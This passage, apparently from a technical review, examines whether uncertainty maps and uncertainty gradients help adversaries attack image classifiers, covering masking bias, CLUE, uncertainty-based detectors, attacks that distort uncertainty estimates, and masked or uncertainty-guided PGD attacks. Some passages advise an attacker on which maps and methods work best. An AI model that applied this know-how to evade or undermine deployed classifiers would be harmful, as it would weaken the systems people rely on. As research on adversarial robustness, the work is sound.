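Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, and they found it throughout ImageNet. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the network's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter of the image missing, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. Covering the least important patches first also changed the predictions quickly, so the masking itself probably caused the changes.

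The colour that replaces the missing pixels matters too. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which finds important regions by blanking out parts of the image, with eight replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the regions it selected with different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

This is a serious problem for the uncertainty term in Dia and colleagues' objective. Against an undefended classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, their masks selected about 55% of the values, so nearly half of each masked image was zero. The estimated uncertainty of such an image may reflect its unnatural appearance as much as its content. Handwritten digits are less affected because their background is already black, but masking can turn one digit into another. A 7 without its top bar looks like a 1, and the classifier may label it as a 1 with high confidence.

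Masking can also make networks disagree when they agree on the complete image. Suppose one network gets 0.2 of its score from region A and 1.8 from region B, and another gets the reverse. Both give the complete image a score of 2, so their mutual information is zero. If the attacker keeps only A or only B, one network gives it a score of 0.2 and the other 1.8, and the mutual information rises to 0.059 nats.

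Jain and colleagues found two remedies. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches missing greatly reduced the bias. This helps someone designing a classifier, but an attacker who retrained the network would be mapping a different one from the one he wants to fool. The other remedy works for vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and process each as a token. A transformer can leave out a region's tokens instead of replacing the region with a black square. With this method, the transformer they tested usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one.

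Words can be deleted from a text without putting anything like a black square in their place, but the remaining words may still be unlike anything in the training data. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question or sentence, as long as the model kept its prediction. This often left only one or two words. One reading-comprehension model gave the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" was left.

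People could not make sense of these fragments. Their exact-match score on the reading-comprehension questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. Low entropy therefore does not show that the remaining words contain enough evidence for the prediction. A rule that removes words until the entropy rises would miss words that readers consider essential.

The importance of a word also depended on which other words were present. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after Feng and colleagues deleted one word, the least important at the time. A value for one word may therefore hold only while the rest of the sentence stays the same.

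Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by further training the models to give high-entropy predictions for the fragments. Afterwards, the shortest version of a reading-comprehension question that preserved the prediction averaged 4.97 words, up from 2.27, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. So the entropy of an incomplete input depends heavily on whether the model was trained on such inputs.

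### The gradient of uncertainty

An attacker can avoid masked images by computing the gradient of the entropy, which measures how the entropy would respond to a small change in each pixel of the complete image. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method of this kind by Depeweg and colleagues, which averages the size of the gradient over a test set to find the input features that affect uncertainty most.

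With two classes, this gradient has a simple form. If $z$ is the score and $p$ the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\nabla_x H = -z\,p(1-p)\,\nabla_x z$$

The factor multiplying $\nabla_x z$ is the same for all pixels, so the map ranks them in exactly the same order as the ordinary gradient of the score. In the two-region example, the gradient of the entropy has a norm of 0.21 in A and 4.2 in B, so it correctly selects B. But an attacker who already has the gradient of the score learns nothing more about where to attack from the gradient of the entropy.

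When the prediction is evenly split, $z$ is zero and the map is blank, even though the entropy is at its maximum and the smallest change could flip the prediction. With more than two classes, the gradient of the entropy combines the gradients of several scores and can rank the pixels differently.

The gradient of mutual information has a similar weakness. Mutual information can't be negative, so wherever it is zero it is at its minimum, and its gradient is zero too. The map is therefore blank for the two networks that rely on different regions of the same image.

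Antorán and colleagues object that the gradient of uncertainty usually leads away from realistic images. They changed an image of an ambiguous digit in the direction that reduced predictive entropy fastest. The network became more certain, but the image looked like the same digit with noise added. Such a change is an adversarial attack on the uncertainty and doesn't reveal what was ambiguous about the digit. This matters less to an attacker, who doesn't need the changed image to be realistic or to explain the uncertainty.

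### Changing the image until the model is certain

Antorán and colleagues look instead for the smallest realistic change that would make the model certain. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), uses an autoencoder to restrict the search to images that resemble the training data. It searches for a latent representation $z$ that minimizes

$$H(y \mid \hat{x}(z)) + d(\hat{x}(z), x_0)$$

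where $x_0$ is the original image, $\hat{x}(z)$ is the image that the autoencoder builds from $z$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The search starts from the original image's own representation and takes at most 35 steps. The map is then the difference between the original and the new image, squared so that large differences stand out. For one ambiguous digit, CLUE redrew the lower part, which suggests that this part had caused the uncertainty.

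Such an explanation is hard to test because nobody knows the true source of a network's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues solved this by training a generative model on real data, using it to generate artificial labelled examples, and training the classifier on those. Because the generative model could also calculate the true probability of each label, they could check whether a change made the example itself less ambiguous or only misled the classifier. They report that CLUE outperformed the alternatives and helped people predict which new inputs would make the network uncertain.

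This is one of the more convincing tests of uncertainty attribution, since it can detect explanations that merely fool the classifier. But it doesn't show that CLUE's regions are good places to attack. CLUE gives several answers for the same image when the search starts from slightly different points. Antorán and colleagues use this to show the user different explanations, but it means that the uncertainty may not belong to any single region.

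Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, work published in 2024, also look for changes that reduce uncertainty, but without a generative model. They learn a mask $M$ that selects the regions to replace with a blurred version of the image, $\hat{x}$:

$$\min_M\; U\big((1-M)\odot x + M \odot \hat{x}\big) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert$$

Dia and colleagues want the selected region to be uncertain on its own. Wang and colleagues' objective looks similar, but they want the rest of the image to become more certain once they blur the selected region. They chose blurring because blacking out a region always increased the uncertainty, even when that region was the source of the problem. They also learn how strongly to blur.

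If we apply their rule to the two-region image but replace regions with zeros, it selects neither region, because removing either one raises the entropy. So for the same image, one rule selects A, one selects B, and one selects neither.

Their rule works better when two parts of an image conflict. Suppose region A contributes 3 to the score and region B contributes −3. The total is zero, so the entropy is 0.693 nats, but removing either region lowers it to 0.191. The uncertainty comes from the combination and belongs to neither region more than the other. Jeong and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of the Statue of Liberty with a parachutist above it. Their classifier had no class for statues and assigned most of the probability to parachute (0.47) and church (0.33), apparently because the statue resembled a church tower.

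### Tests that depend on the kind of change

Wang and colleagues tested their method by replacing a square patch of each test image with the same part of a training image. They kept the 500 images whose uncertainty rose most and checked whether they could locate the patch from the map. They scored the overlap between the true patch and the one found from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, their method scored 0.713, compared with 0.109 for the plain gradient of the uncertainty and 0.218 for occlusion, which covers one small area at a time.

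Most of this advantage came from the Segment Anything Model, a separate network that divides an image into objects and parts. Wang and colleagues built the mask from its segments. Without the segments and the other refinements, their method scored 0.333 on CIFAR-10, and adding the segments alone raised this to 0.648. Because a pasted square has visible edges, the segmentation network may have found many of the patches that way. On PartImageNet, a set of larger photographs, a gradient-based method designed for uncertainty found the patch in 69.5% of images, compared with 63.5% for Wang and colleagues' method, although their method had a slightly higher average overlap.

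In another test, they took the 500 most uncertain images, changed only the pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured how much of the uncertainty disappeared. They changed the pixels either by gradient descent on the uncertainty or by blurring. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Map | Gradient descent on 1% of pixels | Blurring 2% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 88.5% | 34.3% |
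| Occlusion | 94.0% | 73.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.4% | 86.0% |

The plain gradient was nearly as good as the other maps for changes that follow the gradient, but much worse for blurring. An attacker who plans to use projected gradient descent should therefore prefer a gradient-based map to one based on blurring or covering.

The test also shows how easy it is to change a network's uncertainty. One percent of a CIFAR-10 image is about ten pixels, and optimizing those ten removed roughly nine tenths of the uncertainty. The original ambiguity was probably not confined to ten pixels. More likely, the optimization found a small adversarial change that made the network confident. If so, the test measures where uncertainty is easy to manipulate rather than where it came from.

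### Recent maps and their reliability

Jeong and colleagues try to make separate maps for two kinds of uncertainty: vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, and dissonance, which is a conflict between classes. Their classifier gives each class an amount of evidence instead of a probability. It converts the evidence into a belief $b_k$ for each class $k$ and a vacuity for the whole image, which add up to 1. A gradient-based method then produces a map $A_k$ of the pixels that matter for each class, scaled from 0 to 1. The vacuity at each pixel is

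$$u = 1 - \sum_k b_k A_k$$

This formula gives the highest vacuity to pixels that don't matter for any class. Suppose the classifier has a belief of 0.99 that an image shows a 7, so the vacuity of the whole image is 0.01. A background pixel that the classifier ignores still gets a vacuity of 1, while the most important pixel gets 0.01. The map is essentially an inverted importance map, so an attacker who chose the pixels with the highest vacuity would usually be changing the ones that have the least effect.

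Their deletion test does not rule this out. They expected that deleting the highest-vacuity pixels would increase the classifier's belief in the right class. On CIFAR-10, deleting these pixels first gave a score of 0.40 on their measure of lost belief, and deleting the lowest-vacuity pixels first gave 0.49. Deleting the supposedly uncertain pixels first therefore did less harm but still didn't help, as one would expect if the map simply marks unimportant pixels.

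Dissonance has a different limitation, because its formula gives a high value only to pixels that are important for both competing classes. In the photograph of the statue and the parachutist, the evidence for each class comes from a separate object, so the formula should give most of the objects' pixels low values even though the objects cause the conflict.

A method that Bley and colleagues published in 2025 explains the prediction of each network in an ensemble by calculating how much each pixel contributes to it, and uses the variance of those contributions across the networks as the pixel's uncertainty. For the two networks that rely on different regions, region A contributes 0.2 to one score and 1.8 to the other, a variance of 0.64. Region B has the same variance, but the differences cancel out, so the variance of the total score is zero. The method therefore detects a disagreement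 that mutual information misses. But its values add up to the uncertainty of the prediction only when combined with the covariances between regions, which a map of single pixels leaves out.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, using several ways of calculating the contributions. They created the different versions of each network by switching off random units or connections. In one test, they made part of an input abnormal and checked whether that part rose in the uncertainty ranking. The test worked well with the gradient-based methods for wines described by 11 chemical and physical measurements. When they set a measurement that had ranked tenth far above its usual value, it typically rose to about third.

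On MNIST digits the result was the opposite. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, and on average the patches fell in the ranking with every method they tried. A patch in 100th place would have dropped to between 114th and 144th. They could not tell whether the maps were wrong or whether inverting patches was a poor test. The maps were almost identical when they repeated the calculation with different random numbers, so a map can be consistent and still fail to highlight an obvious abnormality.

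Schiller and colleagues had similar doubts about the common test that removes the most uncertain features and checks whether the uncertainty falls. Removing a feature can make the input unlike the training data and so add new uncertainty, as Jain and colleagues' results would suggest. They also checked whether the test ranked inputs from easy to hard in the same order whichever method produced the map. The rankings had a correlation of 0.82 for the wines but only 0.04 for the digits. For images, a good score on this test is weak evidence that a map has found the source of the uncertainty.

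## Whether adversarial examples lie where the model is poorly constrained

A map of uncertainty helps an attacker only if high uncertainty shows where the model makes mistakes. The usual reason to expect this is the hypothesis, which Smith and Gal defend, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, the thin part of input space that those images occupy, and that the model extrapolates freely there. Handwritten digits, for example, fill only a tiny part of their 784-dimensional space, because almost every combination of 784 brightness values looks like static. A small change can therefore move a digit off the manifold. The training set has no examples there, so it may do little to determine what the network predicts.

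### What the hypothesis claims

The case for uncertainty-guided attacks depends on two claims. The first is that the finished adversarial example lies in a region where the model is poorly constrained. The second is that the model's uncertainty about the clean image shows which changes lead there. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, because researchers have mainly wanted to detect adversarial examples after the attack. An attacker who maps the model's uncertainty before starting also needs the second to be true.

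Being off the manifold is also different from being poorly constrained. The barred 7 is a natural image, but the training data may still leave its label undetermined. If the training data determine every weight of a linear classifier exactly, they also determine its prediction for any image, including static. So an adversarial example can be unnatural even where the training data constrain the model's prediction well.

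### A detector that works in reverse

Smith and Gal tested whether adversarial examples lie where the model is poorly constrained, using photographs of cats and dogs. They attacked the images with three methods: a single gradient step, the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats such steps, and a variant with momentum, which also uses earlier gradients. They checked whether uncertainty could separate the attacked images from ordinary photographs and photographs with random noise.

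Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen image from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. With Monte Carlo dropout and the smaller of their two budgets, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Labels changed | AUC for entropy | AUC for mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
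| Basic Iterative Method | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Iterative with momentum | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Predictive entropy also separates attacked images from clean ones, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful. Entropy's AUC of 0.071 means that the attacked image had the lower entropy in about 93% of pairs, so a detector that flagged low entropy would score 0.929, well above the 0.728 for mutual information. An attacker who knew about such a detector could easily evade it by stopping before the network became so confident.

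Smith and Gal suspect that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, which would explain their high entropy. If so, entropy can fall during an attack while mutual information rises. Suppose every dropout run gives the clean photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat and 0.3 of being a dog. The entropy is 0.611 nats and the mutual information is zero. After the attack, half the runs give "dog" a probability of 0.999 and the other half give it 0.9. The entropy falls to 0.200, but the mutual information rises to 0.033 because the runs no longer give identical probabilities.

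The test gives the destination claim moderate support at best. Even for the Basic Iterative Method, the attacked image had the lower mutual information in more than a quarter of pairs. For the single-step attack, mutual information was barely better than guessing. Smith and Gal suspected that this was related to the attack's low success rate, but when they left out the failed attacks, the score fell from 0.557 to 0.497.

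They also argue that dropout makes networks harder to attack, and take this as evidence that adversarial examples result from how we train networks and are not intrinsic to them. But in their figures for cats and dogs, the Basic Iterative Method changed more labels with dropout (90.0%) than without it (75.7%).

### How far the attack goes past the boundary

The entropy of an adversarial example depends heavily on when the attack stops. Take a linear classifier of 1s and 7s with a gradient norm of 20, and an image with a score of 2:

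| Change in every pixel | Score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.365 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.365 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 0.090 |

The image reaches the decision boundary at 0.1 and returns to its original entropy at 0.2. If the attack goes more than twice the distance to the boundary, the classifier is more confident of the wrong label than it was of the right one. High entropy after an attack may therefore only mean that the attack barely succeeded, and low entropy that it had more budget than it needed. Neither is evidence about the training data, since this classifier has the same weights everywhere.

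This helps explain results that look contradictory. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network, allowing each pixel to change by 8/255, and measured uncertainty with a deep ensemble of ten. They kept only images that the attacked network had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. With the single-step fast gradient sign method, the entropy of the attacked network rose, and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose more clearly. Measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty detected these images best, while the epistemic measures did surprisingly badly.

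With projected gradient descent, the attacked network's entropy fell below its level for clean images, as in the cats-and-dogs test, while the entropy of the average prediction rose slightly. The epistemic measures became the best detectors, so the claim that they fail on adversarial examples is true only of the single-step attack.

The likely reason is the distance each attack travels. A single large step follows the gradient at the clean image, which may no longer be accurate where the step ends, so many successful single-step attacks probably end just past the boundary. Projected gradient descent corrects its direction at every step and can go much further past the boundary within the same perturbation budget.

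The single-step results still differ between the two papers, since entropy gave almost no signal for cats and dogs. The starting images may explain the difference. If the network is already unsure about many ordinary photographs, an attacked image near the boundary doesn't stand out. Schweighofer and colleagues kept only images the network classified correctly, which excludes many of the ones it was unsure about.

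They also tried flagging inputs with low uncertainty, instead of high uncertainty, after projected gradient descent. The attacked network's own entropy then worked best for detection, but they warn that an attacker could defeat this detector by keeping the entropy close to its original value.

### Networks that disagree after the attack

An ensemble can help to show whether an attack exploits a gap in the training data. Suppose four networks each give an image a score of 2, and an attack on the first network lowers its score to −4. If the attack used a corner that was black in every training image, the other three networks may hardly respond. If it used the top bar of a 7, all four may respond alike:

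| | Entropy of the attacked network | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0 |
| After an attack that moves one network | 0.090 | 0.638 | 0.341 |
| After an attack that moves all four | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |

When Schweighofer and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the attacked network became more confident, the average prediction became slightly less confident, and disagreement between networks was the best sign of an attack. These results resemble those of the attack that moves one network's prediction. They are the best evidence here that adversarial examples lie where the model is poorly constrained, because they suggest that the attacks partly exploited peculiarities of one network that the training data had not determined.

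But the attacker had no reason to fool the other networks. An attack that made the ensemble's average prediction confident would also make the mutual information low. Schweighofer and colleagues did not run this attack, but they expected similar results because adversarial examples transfer well between networks of similar design.

The transfer of attacks between networks is hard to explain under this hypothesis. If each network extrapolated freely, different networks should extrapolate differently, and an attack on one should rarely fool another. Networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same way, even though the data would permit other predictions. But an ensemble of them would then agree in a region where the data don't determine the prediction, and its mutual information could not reveal that the model is poorly constrained there.

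### Adversarial examples with low uncertainty

Early detectors seemed to confirm that adversarial examples lie where the model is poorly constrained. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe a 2017 detector by Feinman and colleagues that measured the variance between dropout runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 96% of adversarial examples and 1% of ordinary images.

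Carlini and Wagner soon designed an attack that both changed the label and lowered this variance, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues went further and required the model to give the wrong class a probability above 95%, with no more uncertainty than it had for the original image. They called the results high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples.

An image can therefore fool a model without raising its estimated uncertainty. But Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a notably large perturbation to do this, which suggests that low-variance adversarial examples were harder to reach than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that adversarial examples tend to lie where the model is poorly constrained, though not all of them do.

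Smith and Gal answer that such examples may lie in regions far from the data where dropout wrongly gives low uncertainty. This defends the hypothesis but makes it less useful to an attacker, who can compute only the estimated uncertainty.

### Explanations that don't require ignorance

Smith and Gal list several older explanations of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest in 2014, that many small changes add up because network layers respond almost linearly to their inputs. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 brightness values by a weight of size 0.001. Changing every value by 8/255 in the worst direction moves the score by 4.7, enough to overturn a prediction made with 99% confidence.

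Now suppose the classifier has been trained on so much data that no other weights are plausible. Its mutual information is zero for every image, but the attack works just as well. High-dimensional inputs can therefore produce adversarial examples even when the model's parameters are fully determined. The example doesn't refute the hypothesis for real networks, which are not linear and whose parameters are never fully determined, but it shows that a successful attack is not in itself evidence of a poorly constrained region.

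Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary is strongly tilted relative to the line between the centres of the classes. This explanation could be combined with the manifold hypothesis. If natural images hardly vary in some direction, the training data do little to stop the boundary from tilting that way, and a small change in that direction can cross it. Smith and Gal consider many of the older ideas compatible with theirs.

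*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) conflicts more directly with the hypothesis. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a network mistook each for another class, relabelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on them. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. Yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them.

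On this account, the network makes its error because it learned the features well. Other networks learn the same features from the same data, which explains why attacks transfer. The members of an ensemble may therefore agree on the wrong label, and uncertainty would then be a poor guide. However, the experiment does not show that every adversarial perturbation consists of such features, so some attacks may still exploit gaps in the data.

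Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, as the hypothesis says. But when they searched only along the manifold, by changing an image's latent representation, they found adversarial examples there too. They regard these as ordinary generalization errors, which more training data can reduce. Adversarial examples therefore commonly leave the manifold, but they don't have to. An error that more data would correct is also epistemic in the sense used here, even though the image looks natural.

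Some attacks use the same perturbation for many images. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tested such perturbations on seven networks and found that they produced the attacker's chosen label for 58% to nearly 100% of images. A perturbation that works on most images can't depend much on where the model was uncertain about each one.

Sun and colleagues also converted the activations of each hidden layer into a list of numbers that add up to one, and computed the entropy of that list. This entropy measures how evenly activity is spread over the layer's units, so it is not predictive entropy. Altered and clean images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the altered images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation on its own.

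They interpret this to mean that the perturbation contains a few dominant features that outweigh those of the original image. To test a remedy, they altered images to lower this hidden-layer entropy and retrained the networks to classify them correctly. The attack's average success rate dropped from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. This supports the idea that concentrated activity is part of how the attack works. The result fits the feature-based account, but it doesn't rule out a poorly constrained region, since a network can also respond strongly and confidently to meaningless inputs.

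### Uncertainty can be attacked too

Other attacks change the model's uncertainty without changing its predicted labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that makes networks less confident in their correct predictions and more confident in their errors. The attack needs the true labels, or a good substitute, to determine whether to raise or lower the model's confidence on each image.

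They measured the damage by supposing that a user keeps only a network's most confident predictions, computing the error rate for every possible share kept, and averaging the results. For the ImageNet classifier EfficientNet-B0, changing each brightness value by at most about 1.3 steps out of 255, which is too little to see, raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%. The network's accuracy stayed at 77.67%. At that accuracy, the average would be 55.8% if the network were more confident in every error than in any correct prediction, so the attack left its confidence ranking close to the worst possible.

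Ledda and colleagues focused on making networks overconfident. They used images from CIFAR-10, which the networks had trained on, and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset they had not trained on. Before the attack, the uncertainty estimates could be used to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. As the researchers perturbed the unfamiliar images more strongly, the estimates became less useful, until the networks rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

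The two papers disagree about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than single networks and that resilience increased with ensemble size. Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles of five were the least robust of the methods they tested. A perturbation of 8/255 reduced the variance between the ensemble's members to about 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout.

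The papers use different tests, which may explain the conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv took one gradient step, kept the label fixed, and measured how correct and incorrect predictions were ranked. Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps and measured how far the variance fell. An ensemble may still rank predictions usefully under a weak attack but become very overconfident under a strong one.

The two papers do agree that attacking an uncertainty measure directly was often not the best way to change it. For Monte Carlo dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv did more damage with their larger perturbations by targeting the ordinary confidence of a single run than by targeting the predictive entropy. Ledda and colleagues lowered the variance more by pushing all runs towards the most likely class than by minimizing the variance itself. If the gradient of uncertainty is an inferior guide even for changing uncertainty,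 there is little reason to assume it is a good guide for changing labels.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, extended such attacks to models that represent uncertainty about their parameters. They trained a small Bayesian neural network on MNIST digits and tested it on both digits and pictures of letters. Without an attack, the letters had higher predictive entropy than the digits, as they should. Small changes to the images could raise the entropy of the digits or lower that of the letters until the difference had nearly disappeared, though lowering entropy was harder than raising it.

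Given these results, high uncertainty is only weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar, and low uncertainty is only weak evidence that it is safe. A map of uncertainty is therefore also an unreliable guide for an attacker choosing where to alter an image. In principle, a defender could change the image slightly before releasing it so that the model appeared certain in the places where it is weakest.

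### What a map of the clean image can predict

Even if adversarial examples do lie where the model is poorly constrained, uncertainty about the clean image might not show which direction leads to them. Arce and colleagues illustrate this with a regression model simple enough that its uncertainty can be calculated exactly. It predicts a number from two inputs, whose true coefficients are −1 and 2. When they attacked the prediction, every change to the inputs pointed in the direction of the estimated coefficients. When they instead raised the uncertainty of a model trained on only ten observations, most changes pointed away from the training data.

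A calculation based on their set-up shows how far apart these directions can be. Suppose the model has estimated the coefficients correctly, and the variance of its prediction is 1 plus the squared distance from the centre of the data divided by 11 (roughly what ten observations would give). An attacker starts at the point (2, 0), where the prediction is −2, and can move a distance of 1:

| Direction | New prediction | New variance |
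|---|---|---|
| No change | −2 | 1.36 |
| Fastest increase in uncertainty | −3 | 1.82 |
| Fastest increase in the prediction | 0.24 | 1.29 |

The change that affects the prediction most makes the model slightly more certain. An attacker who could change only one input would also choose the wrong one if he relied on uncertainty, because at this point the uncertainty responds only to the first input, while the second has twice the effect on the prediction. This happens in a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so a better estimate of uncertainty would not solve the problem.

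An ensemble that agrees about a clean image may still disagree about the altered one, as with the two networks that rely on different regions. The size of this disagreement can be estimated. Suppose all the networks give the image the same probability $\mu$ of being a 1, but their scores have different gradients $g$. A small perturbation $v$ changes each score by $g \cdot v$ and each probability by about $\mu(1-\mu)\,g \cdot v$. Inserting this into Toure and Stephens's variance formula gives

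$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mu(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}[g \cdot v]$$

The disagreement an attack produces therefore depends on how much the gradients vary between networks. Suppose four networks all start with a score of 2, and a change to one patch raises the score by 0.31 in two of them and lowers it by 0.31 in the other two. The mutual information rises from zero to only 0.005 nats. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the mutual information, so disagreement that is invisible at the start can become substantial later.

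An uncertainty map can also become outdated during an attack. Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network that estimates uncertainty for every pixel, and show the results for two photographs. Before the attack, uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and where the network had missed an object. When they pushed every pixel's prediction towards the most common class, usually the background, with a budget of 2/255, uncertainty fell across the whole map, including the edges. Another attack, aimed at producing wrong labels, changed much of the segmentation but did not reduce the uncertainty nearly as much. The final map therefore depends on the attack as well as the photograph.

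An attacker can recompute the map during the attack, which gave He and colleagues better results in their attack on captions. But even with an updated map, moving towards higher uncertainty doesn't always help. In ordinary attacks on classifiers, Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty rose until the label changed and then fell as the wrong class took over. Moving towards higher uncertainty therefore helps at first, but after the label changes it pulls the image back towards the decision boundary. An attacker who wants a confident error has to move towards lower uncertainty from that point.

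## Whether attacks guided by uncertainty do better

An attack can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. If choosing pixels or directions by uncertainty causes more errors than other methods within the same budget, attackers have a reason to use it. Few researchers have tested whether it causes more errors, and Dia and colleagues come closest to a direct test.

### Attacking just over half of an image

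Their mask network selects which brightness values an attack may change. They compared projected gradient descent restricted to those values with the same attack on the whole image. Both versions took 100 steps and could change a value by up to 8/255.

Three of the targets were versions of ResNet-32, a convolutional network, that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The first had no defence. The second had learned from images altered by projected gradient descent, a defence known as adversarial training. The third had learned from images altered by StdAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. To check the masks, Dia and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with random ones:

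| | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Trained against StdAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 92.20% | 84.80% | 82.88% |
| Accuracy after an attack on the whole image | 0.00% | 30.60% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy after an attack within the learned mask | 0.00% | 33.32% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy after an attack within a random mask | 0.00% | 61.53% | 76.51% |
| Values changed by the attack on the whole image | 86.92% | 78.61% | 89.33% |
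| Values selected by the learned mask | 55.40% | 55.68% | 86.97% |

The best evidence for the method comes from the adversarially trained classifier. Attacking the whole image lowered its accuracy by 54.20 percentage points, and the masked attack lowered it by 51.48. The masked attack therefore caused 95% as much accuracy loss, while its mask selected about 71% as many values as the whole-image attack changed. Against the StdAdv defence, the mask barely narrowed the attack, because it still selected 86.97% of the values.

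The reduction was larger on STL-10, another collection of photographs, where the share of values fell from 75.82% to 27.17% for the adversarially trained classifier. Both attacks reduced that classifier's accuracy from 63.42% to zero. But Dia and colleagues did not try random masks on STL-10, so it is unclear whether the choice of values mattered.

They also attacked Bayesian networks, which need no surrogate because their own predictions vary. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a defended Bayesian network fell from 77.96% to 1.38% under the full attack, 3.26% with the learned mask and 29.25% with a random one. The learned mask's advantage over random masks therefore doesn't depend on the surrogate's questionable estimates.

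The masks were less useful for ReColor, an attack that transforms an image's colours. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-32, ReColor lowered accuracy by 9.68 points when applied to the whole image and by 6.16 points when restricted to the mask. The mask selected 56% of the values and preserved 64% of the drop in accuracy, only slightly more than its size would suggest.

Changing fewer values also did not always make the attack harder to see. Dia and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images using a network's internal activations and gives 0 for identical images. On 100 images for the adversarially trained STL-10 classifier, the mask reduced the average LPIPS from 0.0690 to 0.0414. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the same defence, the average fell only from 0.0092 to 0.0091.

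### What the random masks leave open

A random mask is a fair comparison only if it lets the attack change as many values as the learned mask does. Dia and colleagues don't report how many values their random masks selected. They gave each value a random probability of selection. If they drew these probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, a random mask would select about half the values.

That would be close to the 55.68% of values the learned mask selects for the adversarially trained classifier, but far below the 86.97% it selects for the classifier trained against StdAdv. In the second case, the learned mask might do better only because it is larger. If the random masks had also selected 87% of the values, it would be hard to explain why accuracy stayed at 76.51% under them when attacking the whole image reduced it to zero.

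Even if the sizes match, a learned mask should beat a random one without any help from uncertainty. Suppose a classifier is linear and its weights follow a bell curve around zero. An attacker who selects the values whose weights are larger than $t$ standard deviations keeps the following share of the full attack's effect on the score:

$$e^{-t^2/2}$$

To select 55.68% of the values, the attacker sets $t$ to about 0.59, which keeps 84% of the effect. A random mask of the same size keeps about 56%. The attacker uses only the gradient, since a linear classifier's weights are its gradient.

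The attack loss in Dia and colleagues' objective could teach the mask network to select values with large gradients even if the uncertainty term contributed nothing. A fair test therefore needs to compare their mask network with one trained without that term, and with a mask that selects the values with the largest gradients. The gradient mask takes far less computation than training a network with a 100-step attack in every round.

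The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was zero with every mask, so the budget was too large to show any difference between the masks.

### Following the gradient of uncertainty

In *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) use uncertainty to choose whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, rather than which pixels to change. They run a network 50 times with dropout, compute the variance of each class's probability, and average the variances over the classes. Their attack changes every pixel in the direction that increases this average. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so pixels with a large effect on the variance change no more than those with a small effect.

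They tested this direction alone and in combination with the ordinary loss gradient. The combined attack repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x U) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where $U$ is the average variance and $L$ is the loss. On images that the networks had classified correctly, the iterative attacks had these success rates:

| Direction | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
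|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| Higher variance | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
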